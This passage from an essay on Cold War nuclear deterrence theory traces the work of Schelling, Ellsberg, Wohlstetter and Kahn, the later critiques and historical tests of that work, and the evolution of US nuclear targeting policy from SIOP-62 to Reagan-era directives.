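A simplified example shows when the process settles. Suppose there are two sides, A and B, and whenever one side's chance of attacking rises by one percentage point, the other's rises by half a point. If a scare raises A's chance by one point, B's rises by half a point, then A's by another quarter, and so on, until A's has risen by about 1.3 points in total. If each side responds with nine-tenths of a point instead, A's total rise is about 5.3 points. If each responds with more than a full point, the increases keep growing and the process never settles. Schelling's general condition for the process to settle was that the two rates of response, multiplied together, must be less than one.

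Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, derived a similar danger from his concept of critical risk. A government that fears a surprise attack can wait, which is best if no attack comes and worst if one does, or it can strike first. The same fraction gives the probability of attack above which striking first is the better choice. Suppose peace is worth 100 to Soviet leaders, striking first 40, and suffering the first blow −100. Their critical risk is then 60/200, or 30 percent.

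Ellsberg applied this to the plan to put unprotected medium-range missiles in Europe. A well-planned Soviet attack would destroy the missiles on the ground, but they would make an American first strike much worse for the Soviet Union. If the value to the Soviet Union of suffering that strike falls to −300, the Soviet critical risk drops to 15 percent. Soviet leaders would also have more reason to expect an American attack. If the United States instead put missiles on submarines, a Soviet first strike would bring terrible retaliation. If that lowered the value of striking first to −80, the critical risk would rise to 90 percent, and Soviet leaders would wait through almost any alarm.

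Ellsberg's argument conflicted with part of Kahn's. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn divided deterrence into three types. Type I deters a direct attack on one's own country. Type II deters extreme provocations, such as an attack on Western Europe, by threatening a nuclear first strike. Type III deters lesser provocations with limited responses. Type II works only if the Soviet Union fears an American first strike. Ellsberg objected that the forces that make such a strike attractive to Washington also lower the critical risk on both sides, which weakens Type I. The two men disagreed about whether Soviet aggression in Europe or mutual panic was the greater danger, and neither's framework could settle the question.

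### How stability became a goal

Strategists now routinely use the word "stability", which Wilson argues Schelling brought over from economics. In the 1940s Schelling trained in the economics of John Maynard Keynes and built models in which national income and total demand adjust to each other. In these models, an increase in investment raises income by more than its own amount, through what Keynesians call the multiplier, and the economy settles down only if the multiplier is finite. The 1958 paper uses the same mathematics, with chances of attack in place of income and demand, and keeps the word "multiplier".

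By Wilson's account, Schelling knew little at the time about protecting nuclear forces, while Wohlstetter knew a great deal but had not been writing about stability. A month after Schelling's paper first circulated, Wohlstetter used the word "stability" in his lecture notes. In September 1958 he added to a draft of "The Delicate Balance of Terror" that the balance was "unstable", then crossed the word out and wrote that it took great ingenuity and realism "to devise a stable equilibrium". By December Schelling was writing that the balance is stable when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back. Kaufmann, Brodie and Kissinger soon took up the idea. Wilson concludes that strategists attached an attractive technical term to policies they already wanted.

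Wilson makes a good case about where the word "stability" came from, but an idea can be right even if its origin was accidental. Ellsberg's fraction also favours forces that can survive an attack, and it uses no Keynesian economics. Wilson's claim that a secure second strike and stability were at first separate ideas is more convincing. The bomber alert made the force more secure but probably harmed stability in Schelling's original sense, because it made a mistaken war more likely.

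Once stability was the aim, arms control could mean having more weapons. Schelling wanted each side to be sure that its weapons would survive an attack, whereas traditional disarmers wanted fewer weapons, especially fewer of those that kill civilians. He supposed that a country needs about 100 missiles left after an attack, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target.

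| Missiles the defender has | Missiles the attacker needs to leave fewer than 100 |
|---|---|
| 200 | more than 200 |
| 400 | more than 800 |
| 800 | more than 2,400 |

With 200 missiles on each side, a little cheating could give one side a successful first strike, but with 800 on each side, a cheater would have to triple its force to do the same. Schelling called this too simplified to be a strong argument for arms races, but he thought it showed that disarmament doesn't always make war less likely. He also suggested that the United States should hope Soviet missile submarines were hard to find, since a Soviet Union with a safe deterrent would have less reason to shoot first.

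Schelling's *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, a 1960 article reprinted in 2005, argued that a country might improve its own military position through military cooperation with potential enemies. *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which he wrote with the political scientist Morton Halperin, built a general approach on this idea. They defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive if it came, and cheaper to prepare for. An agreement could therefore reduce some weapons, leave others alone and even encourage a few.

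Schelling was then running a Harvard–MIT group on arms control that included physicists, economists and historians. In Texas National Security Review's *Understanding Schelling's Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin*, Gavin recalls that Kissinger called it the most interesting intellectual exercise he had ever taken part in. (Gavin also thinks that Schelling's advice on exploiting risk conflicts with his advice on removing it.)

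### Small wars under a stable balance

Snyder argued in a 1965 essay, "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror", that stability at the level of all-out nuclear war might make smaller wars more likely. If neither superpower can gain by an all-out attack, neither needs to fear that the other will answer a border war with one, so a border war looks safer to start. Later writers named this the stability–instability paradox.

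Snyder saw that the argument could also run the other way. Countries may be almost as afraid of a small war that grows step by step as they are of a sudden all-out attack, and that fear would discourage small wars too. He thought the first effect was probably stronger but needed heavy qualification. In Ellsberg's terms, an aggressor with a critical risk of 2 percent will start a border war if it thinks the chance of escalation is 1 percent, and won't if it thinks the chance is 5 percent. So a secure second strike on both sides doesn't determine how often small wars happen. That depends on how well the two governments think they could control the fighting. (Powell later built the paradox into a formal model of brinkmanship.)

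Kahn had more faith that escalation could be controlled. His *On Escalation* (1965) arranged conflict as a ladder of 44 rungs, from "ostensible crisis" at the bottom to "spasm or insensate war" at the top. Six thresholds divide the ladder. The threshold for nuclear use comes between rungs 20 and 21, so more than half of the rungs are above it, including demonstration attacks, attacks on military forces and slow exchanges in which the two sides destroy each other's cities one at a time.

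Kahn meant the ladder as an aid to thought and knew that real governments might skip rungs or climb down. It was useful for showing how many choices lie between doing nothing and destroying everything. A country with an advantage at some rung could threaten to move the conflict there, so advocates of counterforce had a reason to want superiority at every level. But the ladder works only if both governments can tell which rung they are on. Schelling's slope probably better describes a war in which communications are failing and each side has to guess what the other meant.

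### The objections to the method

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician and game theorist at the University of Michigan, attacked the strategists in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). Schelling had called one of his essays on war "magnificent" in 1960. Rapoport argued that the numbers in strategic calculations had no basis. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of fires, but there is no such record for nuclear war between superpowers. He also thought game theory, properly understood, showed the limits of strategic reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who each calculate their own advantage end up worse off than two who cooperate. Finally, he objected that a strategist had to set his conscience aside to enter millions of deaths in a table of payoffs.

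The political scientist Philip Green argued in *Deadly Logic* (1966) that deterrence theory looked like a science but depended on judgements that no technique could supply, about how aggressive the Soviet Union was, how many deaths were acceptable and which policies deserved study. In his view, strategists presented these judgements as expert findings and so took moral and political questions away from the public.

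Schelling reviewed Rapoport's book in 1964 and reduced it to two claims, that strategic thinking is bad and that game theory is to blame. He disagreed with the first and called the second "not a bad guess" but wrong, because strategists had hardly used game theory. He had a point, judging by his own work. Wilson quotes the game theory pioneer Martin Shubik, who reviewed *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1961 and found little evidence of the theory in it. The payoff tables in the 1958 paper are elementary, and Schelling got his spiral only after he stopped treating the two sides as players who anticipate each other.

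This answer does not address Rapoport's complaint about the numbers, since Ellsberg's fraction needs numbers whether or not it counts as game theory. Ellsberg had already replied to that kind of complaint. He wrote that officials who rejected simple models as too crude went on to make decisions with even cruder ones that they had never written down. His own framework was at most "a machine for asking useful questions".

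That is a reasonable defence of some uses of the theory. One needs to know only which way the payoffs move to see that unprotected missiles in Europe would lower the critical risk. Green's objection still applies to the choice of questions. The equations treat the two sides alike, but Wilson notes that the Soviet Union is always the challenger in Schelling's examples of risky threats.

The defence is much weaker when the advice depends on the size of a risk. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling told President Kennedy in a classified paper that if he used nuclear weapons at all, he should use a few to show Soviet leaders the danger of general war. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, objected that the Soviets might mistake the signal for a full-scale attack and launch everything they had, and nobody could say whether the chance of that was 2 percent or 50.

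## Was deterrence theory settled by the mid-1960s?

Walt makes the best-known case that deterrence theory was settled by the mid-1960s. He thinks research on it had reached "something of a dead end" by then. In his view, strategists had settled some questions but could not resolve the rest with the methods they had, and any further advance would need new concepts or better analytical tools. On the unresolved questions, he relies on Trachtenberg's history, *Strategic Thought in America, 1952-1966*.

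Kolodziej (1991), in *Renaissance in Security Studies?*, objected that Walt's history depends on his definition of the field, which covers little besides military force between states. That definition mostly leaves out civil wars, coups and governments that terrorise their own people, as well as critics who thought the Cold War was itself the danger. This is a fair objection to a history of security studies, but a weaker one to the claim about deterrence theory, which was about threats between states from the start.

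### Why the theory got stuck on allies

Walt gives extended deterrence as an example of a question the theory cannot answer. The first-strike forces that seem to make a promise to defend allies believable also make war more likely.

An example with invented figures shows the difficulty, using the strategists' own tools. Suppose country B would gain 10 by invading A's ally C but would lose 500 if A retaliated. B then invades unless it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 2 percent. Suppose also that in a crisis B values peace at 100 and striking first at 40, as in Ellsberg's example. The more of B's missiles A can destroy, the worse it is for B to be struck first.

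| A's ability to destroy B's missiles | Chance, in B's eyes, that A would retaliate for C | Value to B of being struck first | Risk of attack above which B strikes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | −100 | 30% |
| Medium | 3% | −300 | 15% |
| High | 10% | −900 | 6% |

If A has little counterforce capability, B invades C. If A has more, B holds back, but a smaller scare is enough to make it fire first. To choose how much counterforce to build, A needs to know how often B will want to invade, how often false alarms will happen, and how B's beliefs change as A's arsenal grows. A can't learn any of this through more deduction. One could still argue that the theory was settled because it showed that deterring an invasion conflicts with preventing a first strike made out of fear, and that choosing between those aims is a job for governments.

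The 1 percent figure may also be wrong. Walt writes only of an "alleged need" for first-strike options. If Soviet leaders saw a 5 percent chance that the United States would fight a nuclear war over Germany, simply because Germany mattered so much to the Americans, the promise would deter them without any counterforce. Denis Healey, the British defence secretary from 1964 to 1970, used to say that it took 5 percent credibility to deter the Russians but 95 percent to reassure the Europeans. The strategists had a theory of what it took to deter the Russians, but hardly any theory of what it took to reassure the Europeans.

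Gavin (2026) argues in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that the need to reassure allies had a large effect on American strategy. West German leaders wanted to be sure that the United States would use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion, and that it would use them outside Germany. If they lost faith, they might build their own bomb, and Moscow might go to war to stop them. In Gavin's account, the Berlin crisis ended in 1963 with a political bargain: Washington agreed to keep West Germany from having an independent nuclear force, and Moscow stopped pressing its demands on West Berlin. He thinks neither Schelling's advice nor the rest of the literature on stability could have helped Kennedy much in finding that solution.

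### What later work left standing

The idea that all-out nuclear war serves no sensible purpose has lasted best. Rovner argues in *Was There a Nuclear Revolution?* that American peacetime policy fits the theory badly, but leaders' behaviour in crises fits it well. States have readily used other new weapons, yet none has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and leaders with very different temperaments and regimes have pulled back when nuclear war seemed close. An essay in the Virginia Quarterly Review reports that American strategists more or less agree that nuclear weapons helped to prevent a third world war, but "agree to disagree" about the rest.

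The basic vocabulary has also lasted. The political scientist Alex Wilner wrote a chapter on hostile information campaigns for *Deterrence in the 21st Century*, edited by Ouellet, D'Agata and Stewart. He still starts from Snyder's 1959 distinction between denial and punishment, and from the need for a threat that the opponent understands and believes. Writers on terrorism and cyber attacks do the same.

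Fear of retaliation only partly explains why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945. The United States did not use them in Korea, Vietnam or the 1991 Gulf War, against enemies that had none. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald argued that a moral prohibition had developed since then, so that officials came to see nuclear weapons as something a civilised country doesn't use. Schelling had written of "our antinuclear traditions" in 1966, while discussing how the United States might coerce China, but he treated breaking with them mainly as a drawback to weigh. Tannenwald saw the prohibition as a cause of restraint in its own right. Its influence is hard to judge because the officials who spoke of moral revulsion usually had military and diplomatic reasons for restraint as well.

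### Testing the theory on history

In the 1970s scholars began to test deterrence theory on past crises. Jervis (1979), in *Deterrence Theory Revisited*, called this the third wave of research. The first came just after Hiroshima, and the second was the work of Schelling, Wohlstetter and their contemporaries. He considered deterrence theory the most important American theory of international relations, but complained that nobody had defined its scope. It also did not cover how a state could change an opponent's motives or when it should offer rewards.

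The main work of the third wave was *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974), in which Alexander George and Richard Smoke studied eleven cases from the Berlin blockade of 1948 to the Cuban missile crisis. They found that deterrence tends to fail gradually and in different ways. A challenger that thinks the defender has made no commitment may try to quickly seize what it wants, as North Korea did in 1950. One that is unsure about the commitment may start with a small probe that it can call off. If the commitment is clear but the defender has few good ways to honour it, the challenger may apply pressure gradually, as the Soviet Union did in Berlin. A threat of massive retaliation is little use against small probes or gradual pressure.

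The case studies also led Jervis to think that golden-age theorists had overrated commitment. They suggested that opponents pay less attention to how firmly a country has committed itself to fight for something than to how much the country valued it to begin with. Snyder was one of the few earlier theorists to see this. Jervis thought the mistake had serious consequences, because leaders who believe that every commitment affects all the others will fight hard over places of little value. He thought this explained much of American policy in Vietnam.

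Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein went further, arguing that leaders often challenge a commitment because of their own troubles and then persuade themselves that the challenge will work. Egypt attacked Israel in 1973, although its leaders knew that Israel was stronger, because they found the existing situation intolerable. That decision fits the older theory if we also consider how bad staying at peace would be, as Wohlstetter did. But self-deception doesn't fit, because if a leader under pressure ignores evidence that the defender will fight, the defender can gain little by making its threat more credible, and may do harm by making the leader feel more cornered.

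How often this happens is much harder to establish, because historians who study crises mostly see cases where deterrence has already partly failed. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal made this objection in 1989. James Fearon, a political scientist who uses game theory, later showed that the bias can even reverse a result, for example when comparing challenges to allies the defender plainly cares about with challenges to allies it cares about less.

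| | Important ally | Less important ally |
|---|---|---|
| Challengers that start a crisis | 5 | 50 |
| Challengers that go on to attack | 4 | 10 |
| Share of crises in which deterrence works | 20% | 80% |

The important ally suffers fewer attacks because only the most determined challengers are willing to start a crisis over it. Looking only at crises therefore gives the false impression that caring about an ally makes deterrence less effective. This makes the case studies poor evidence of how often deterrence fails, though they are good evidence of how it fails.

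### Who controls the weapons?

Wohlstetter had listed getting an order through as one of the hurdles for a retaliatory force, but most early theory treated each side's forces as obedient. From the late 1970s, John Steinbruner, Paul Bracken, Bruce Blair and Scott Sagan studied how American forces actually worked. Steinbruner argued that fewer than a hundred well-aimed warheads could wreck the American command system, even if thousands of weapons survived. In the earlier example of the two forces, Force Y destroys about 36 targets after a first strike if 70 percent of its surviving missiles receive the order, but only about five if 10 percent do.

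The obvious remedy for a vulnerable command system is to let commanders fire without a new order from the president. American presidents did delegate some of this authority, but delegation makes an unauthorised or mistaken launch more likely. A government can also plan to fire before its command system is hit, and Blair thought the weakness of American command put strong pressure on the United States to do so. Bracken worried that the two sides' warning systems, with their radars and duty officers, had become so closely linked that an alert by one side would set off an alert by the other, a spiral that Schelling had modelled with equations in 1958.

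Sagan found that mistakes of this kind had nearly happened. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, which was probably a bear. The sabotage alarm spread to other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, the one that ordered interceptors to take off. Pilots of nuclear-armed aircraft were ready to leave when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Walt summarizes this research as showing that civilian leaders knew less about American nuclear operations, and had less control over them, than theorists had supposed.

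This work revised the idea of second-strike capability without refuting it. A count of surviving warheads leaves out two problems. A surviving missile is useful only if someone with authority can still launch it, and the measures that guarantee this can make accidental war more likely.

### New mathematics and new data

Game theory had also improved since Schelling's elementary tables. By the 1980s economists knew how to analyse games in which each player has private information, and Powell used their methods to model brinkmanship. One result is that the more resolved side can lose. Suppose A would accept a 7 percent risk of war and B only 4 percent, but B has behaved so boldly that A thinks B would accept 10. A may give way early, though it would have won by holding on. Schelling had understood bluffing, but the models showed how much the outcome of a crisis depends on what each side believes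 at the start.

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, given that war damages both sides. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and fighting would do 20 worth of damage to each side. Fighting is then worth 40 to A and 20 to B, so both would prefer any division that gives A between 40 and 80. If they fight anyway, something must have kept them from such a deal. Each may be hiding how strong or determined it is, or one side may be unable to trust the other to keep a bargain once it becomes tempting to break it, which is called a commitment problem.

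Surprise attack is an example of a commitment problem. If whichever side strikes first has a 90 percent chance of winning, a first strike is worth 70 to each side. They would need 140 between them to prefer peace, but there is only 100 to divide. Neither side can therefore believe the other's promise not to attack, even if both are sane and understand each other. Fearon thus put Schelling's fear of surprise attack into a general theory of war, and the commitment problem became one of the standard concepts in the study of international conflict.

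Researchers used statistics to revisit the older question of whether having more nuclear weapons helps in a crisis. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Matthew Kroenig looked at 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises between 1945 and 2001, counting each pair twice, once from each side. He found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way, even after allowing for conventional strength. He argued that this was because a state with more warheads would suffer somewhat less in a nuclear war, so it can accept more risk.

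In the same issue, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann published *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, a study of more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001, each demanding that another state change its behaviour. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. *Rethinking the Bomb* quotes their later conclusion that atomic bombs "have bought precious little coercive leverage for states".

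The two results can both be right, because Kroenig compared nuclear states with one another and counted success in defending the status quo, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether nuclear weapons help to change it. Neither result is conclusive. Kroenig's pairings come from a small number of crises, and the United States was the stronger side in many of them, so it is hard to separate the effect of its warheads from the effects of its other sources of power. Many of the threats that Sechser and Fuhrmann studied concerned minor disputes in which nobody expected nuclear weapons to matter.

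### Was strategic stability ever one idea?

Gavin's doubts begin with the conflict between Schelling's two aims, reducing the risk of nuclear war and exploiting that risk. Schelling pursued both in 1961, in his book with Halperin and in his Berlin paper. The president's national security adviser said the Berlin paper made a "deep impression" on Kennedy. Gavin argues that the whole group shared this conflict, and quotes Trachtenberg: "the same people were attracted to both approaches, often at the same time".

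The two aims conflict less than Gavin suggests. Schelling's threats depend on stability in one sense, because brinkmanship is safest when both forces can survive an attack. Otherwise a little shared risk might push one side into striking first. The aims do conflict over accidents. If both governments had perfect warning and perfect control of their weapons, Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" would carry no risk of accidental war, so anyone who wants to use it has to want some of that risk to remain.

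"Stability" also came to cover several conditions that don't always go together. In Schelling's own example, a first strike is harder when each side has 800 missiles than when each has 200, but two countries that build up to 800 have been in an arms race. In the 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile aimed at Western Europe. Because it was mobile, it was hard to destroy, which was one of the criteria for stability that American negotiators had put forward. But its deployment helped bring on what Gavin calls the last great superpower crisis of the Cold War. Gavin also cites the physicist James Acton, who found that supporters of strategic stability have never agreed on a definition.

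Gavin also argues that the strategists had their history wrong. They feared a war that nobody wanted, and their model was 1914, when they believed mobilisation schedules had pushed governments into war. Most historians now think that governments chose that war for political reasons. The attack on Pearl Harbor was a surprise only in its location and timing, because both sides knew that Washington's demand that Japan give up its conquests in China made war likely. If Gavin is right, the theory exaggerated the role of weapons in causing wars. But the record before 1945 offers only limited reassurance, because no government then had to decide within minutes whether an attack was real. The false alarm at Volk Field is better evidence about that danger than anything from 1914.

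The narrow idea of stability, that neither side should gain by striking first, is coherent, and later research has done little to undermine it. But as a general aim of policy, "stability" referred to several goals, and deterrence theory had no rule for choosing among them.

### New concepts and old disagreements

New concepts in deterrence theory came more slowly after the mid-1960s, but they did not stop. Between 1954 and 1961, strategists developed the ideas of the second strike, critical risk, the threat that leaves something to chance, the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and the distinction between denial and punishment. Perhaps two ideas of similar importance appeared in the next forty years, the commitment problem and the nuclear taboo, and Schelling had already touched on both. Research on command and control changed what analysts had to measure more than how they stated the problem.

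Wilner considers the field much more active. He describes a quiet period in the 1990s, a fourth wave of deterrence research after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and possibly a fifth now. He concludes that "deterrence never goes stale because it never stops moving". But most of this research extends deterrence to new opponents, such as terrorists and hackers, and a field can do a lot of that while adding few core concepts. For example, Wilner proposes deterring terrorist groups by attacking the religious or political justifications they offer their supporters. This is a new kind of pressure, but it still works by lowering what the group expects to gain or raising what it expects to lose.

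Walt had said that progress would require new concepts or better tools, and the later work supports that view better than the view that deterrence theory was complete. The important advances came from opened archives, organisation theory and better game theory, most of which the RAND strategists didn't have. Those strategists had already learned nearly all they could from their own methods.

Strategists made no comparable progress towards agreement. McNamara described the nuclear debate of the 1960s as ranging from people who thought the United States had far too many weapons to people who wanted a full first-strike force, and the U.S. Naval Institute objected in 1966 that even these were not its real boundaries. That year, two decades after *The Absolute Weapon*, Brodie published *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*. According to The New York Review of Books, he now argued that the United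 States should be far more willing to use battlefield nuclear weapons in Europe, because its fear of escalation was weakening deterrence. Strategists also disagreed about how much a country needs to deter an attack. Wohlstetter called the requirements "stringent" in the 1950s, but decades later Kenneth Waltz, one of the most influential theorists of international relations, wrote that "not much is required to deter".

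## Why did counterforce survive McNamara's turn to assured destruction?

Strategists could leave open how much is enough to deter an attack, but officials could not. A defence secretary has to ask Congress for a particular number of missiles, and military planners have to assign each one a target. Between 1961 and 1991, American officials changed their declared targeting policy several times, but the war plan changed much less.

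### One plan for the whole arsenal

Until 1960 the Air Force, the Navy and the regional commands each planned their own nuclear attacks, often on the same targets. The first plan to combine them was the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62, which took effect in April 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff described it to President Kennedy that September in a briefing, *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)*. Planners working under the head of Strategic Air Command started with more than 80,000 potential targets, chose 3,729 installations and grouped them around 1,060 aim points. The United States could launch 1,685 weapons with fifteen minutes' warning, or 3,267 with at least fourteen hours to prepare. The plan had fourteen "options", but they differed mainly in how long the forces had to get ready.

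About 800 of the aim points were military, so SIOP-62 was largely a counterforce plan. Still, the Joint Chiefs estimated that the full attack would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China, as Burr (2020) reports in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*. Even if the United States struck first, it would severely damage only 42 percent of the Soviet Union's strategic attack forces.

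The plan was so large partly because the planners wanted near-certainty that a weapon would reach each target. Eisenhower had approved a minimum chance of 75 percent. The historian David Alan Rosenberg, who reconstructed SAC's planning from declassified records in "The Origins of Overkill" (1983), found evidence suggesting that the planners wanted up to 97 percent for the first 200 aim points, according to *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), an article on the website Unredacted. If each weapon has a 75 percent chance of arriving, one weapon meets Eisenhower's standard. Two give 94 percent and three give 98, so the higher standard takes three weapons per target instead of one.

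Rosenberg also showed that during the 1950s SAC had largely set its own requirements. When intelligence officers found more Soviet targets, SAC asked for more weapons to cover them. Burr adds that nobody in Washington had the job of asking whether SIOP-62 needed all its weapons, and the planners found a use for every weapon the services supplied.

### McNamara's two doctrines

The National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007) reports that SIOP-62 appalled McNamara. Kaufmann had briefed him in February 1961 on an alternative developed at RAND. Under this plan, the United States would attack Soviet forces, spare Soviet cities, and keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy the cities later. This would give Soviet leaders a reason to spare American cities.

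McNamara made this policy public in June 1962 at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor. In the speech, known as *The No-Cities Doctrine*, he said the main objective in a nuclear war should be "the destruction of the enemy's forces, not of his civilian population". He also called small national nuclear forces aimed at cities dangerous, expensive and lacking in credibility, at a time when France was building one.

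The doctrine worked only if Soviet leaders could tell that the United States was sparing their cities. The Joint Chiefs had already told Kennedy that they doubted this, because so many military targets were near cities and fallout would spread. The National Security Archive (2018) cites estimates from the period of 70 million Soviet deaths from a surprise attack on military and urban targets, and 55 million from an attack on military targets alone, with weapons exploding at ground level. After 55 million deaths, Soviet leaders would probably not have recognized that the United States was holding back.

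The other problem was cost, because the Air Force could justify more missiles whenever the Soviet Union built some. In September 1963 McNamara told General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that deterrence required a force able to kill 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. He made this standard, assured destruction, the basis of his budget that December and announced it in February 1965. He later lowered the population figure to 20 to 25 percent. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes two of his aides, Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who called the criterion a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense".

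Their office calculated what American retaliation would do to the Soviet Union in 1972.

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 116 million | 47% | 77% |

The first warheads fall on the largest cities and later ones on smaller and smaller towns, so each additional warhead destroys less. McNamara's criterion falls close to the point where further weapons add little, so it reflected American costs as much as any knowledge of what Soviet leaders feared. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, thought far less would deter real leaders. In *Reducing U.S. and Soviet nuclear arsenals*, Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985) quote his view that "ten bombs on ten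 cities would be a disaster beyond history". They also point out that the official death estimates seem to leave out fallout and economic collapse.

The criterion was useful because it set a point at which McNamara could stop buying weapons. In *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), a Department of Defense memorandum, he told President Johnson that the services wanted $50.5 billion for strategic forces over five years. He recommended $27.3 billion and held the number of Minutemen, the main land-based missiles, at 1,000.

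The memorandum also explained why he would not pay for much damage limitation. A $35.7 billion programme of defences and extra missiles might reduce American deaths in a Soviet first strike from 130–135 million to 50–80 million. But if the Soviet Union responded with more missiles and defences of its own, a similar programme would leave 75–100 million dead. The United States would also have to spend nearly $12 billion more just to keep its ability to retaliate.

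### The targets stay the same

Assured destruction was a rule for deciding how many weapons to buy, not where planners in Omaha should aim them. In June 1964, six months after McNamara adopted the standard, the guidance for the war plan still ranked Soviet nuclear forces first as targets and cities second. The National Security Archive reports that the guidance required a 95 percent chance of severe damage to the most important nuclear targets. In 1969 the smallest attack in the plan still used about 1,750 weapons.

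Counterforce survived partly because the United States had more weapons than assured destruction required. In 1967 McNamara said that the alert forces carried more than 2,200 weapons and that 400 would be enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The rest were partly insurance against a first strike, but any that survived would still need targets. In a December 1964 memorandum, published by the National Security Archive, McNamara assigned the forces not needed for assured destruction to damage limitation. So the gap between doctrine and targeting was partly a misunderstanding by people who mistook assured destruction, a rule for deciding how many weapons to buy, for a war plan.

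McNamara's limit on the number of missiles also restrained counterforce less than it seemed to. In 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles with several warheads, each able to hit a different target. McNamara had approved these while holding the number of missiles steady. Burr describes a 1964 letter in which Jack Ruina, an MIT professor and government adviser, predicted that accurate multiple warheads would make counterforce much easier. By 1970 Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official, expected the United States to have more than 7,000 warheads on its Minuteman and submarine missiles by 1976. He wanted to ban multiple warheads because Soviet leaders would assume that some were meant for their silos. Kissinger, who had supported the programme as Nixon's adviser, later said he wished he had thought through its implications more carefully.

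### Schlesinger's limited options

McNamara had expected the Soviet Union to accept a smaller force than America's. The CIA predicted that it would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by 1970, but Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the actual number at 1,440. According to *Knowing Your Enemy* (Balzer 2024), James Schlesinger, an economist who worked at RAND in the 1960s and became defence secretary in 1973, believed the forecasts had failed because McNamara assumed Soviet leaders reasoned as he did.

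Schlesinger had two arguments for counterforce. The first was that a president who could only destroy cities would be unlikely to respond to a small attack, since the Soviet Union could then destroy American cities. A president with options for smaller strikes would have a more believable threat and might be able to end a war early. The second was that accurate American weapons would push the Soviet Union into spending more on defence. Soviet leaders remembered the German invasion of 1941 and had spent heavily on air defences and hardened silos, which those weapons would make obsolete.

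McNamara and Schlesinger therefore drew opposite conclusions from the prospect of a Soviet reaction. McNamara opposed buying counterforce weapons because the reaction would cancel their benefit. Schlesinger welcomed a reaction if it cost the Soviet Union more than it cost the United States. Balzer, who sides with Schlesinger, quotes a senior Russian official who blamed the Soviet build-up on "a kind of internal arms race" inside the defence industry. That counts against McNamara's theory that each side was reacting to the other, but also against Schlesinger's, since American purchases could not direct Soviet spending if Soviet factories were mostly competing with one another.

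In January 1974 Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), which ordered planners to prepare limited nuclear attacks that might stop a war before it destroyed everything. Schlesinger's instructions that April covered such attacks only in general terms, but specified that large attacks should damage about 70 percent of the industry that supported the Soviet or Chinese war effort. The next war plan took effect in early 1976, and Burr reports that it contained no limited strikes.

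### Nitze, Team B and PD-59

Nitze, by then out of government, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1976 that the Soviet Union might soon be able to win a nuclear crisis. It could use part of its force to destroy most American land-based missiles. The president would still have submarines, but their missiles were too inaccurate to destroy silos, so he could do little except attack Soviet cities. The Soviet Union would then destroy American cities with the missiles it had held back. The president might not retaliate if he expected this, and if both governments understood that, the United States might give way before anyone fired.

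That year George H. W. Bush, the director of the CIA, appointed a panel of outsiders, including Nitze, to examine the agency's evidence on Soviet aims. The panel, called Team B, reported that the official estimates played down the Soviet commitment to "a war-winning capability". The agency had underestimated Soviet missiles in the 1960s, but Team B made large errors in the other direction. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235.

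Jimmy Carter was elected as a critic of high military spending, but in July 1980 he signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), which called for forces able to deny the Soviet Union anything it could regard as victory. The United States would retaliate mainly against military forces and command centres, and would keep its most survivable weapons in reserve for a long war. William Odom, a military adviser who helped write the directive, wanted commanders to be able to strike, look for new targets and strike again.

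Ronald Reagan's directives kept most of this and went a little further. According to a classified 1982 statement, the United States intended "to control escalation and to prevail" if war came. In January 1984 Reagan told Congress that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

The officers in Omaha followed both presidents' instructions loosely at best. Burr writes that every option they drew up was a large attack, and that even the options meant to spare cities would have destroyed them. Civilian officials took years to find this out.

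### Would counterforce have made a difference?

Colin Gray, a British-born strategist who advised the Reagan administration, made the boldest case for counterforce. In "Victory Is Possible" (1980), he and Keith Payne argued that a country's threat to start a war is not believable if it has no idea how to survive the war or what the war would achieve. They wanted to target the Soviet state's means of control, such as its leaders, police and communications, because its rulers valued these most. They thought this strategy, combined with civil and missile defences, might hold American deaths to about 20 million, a large loss but one low enough to make American threats on behalf of allies credible.

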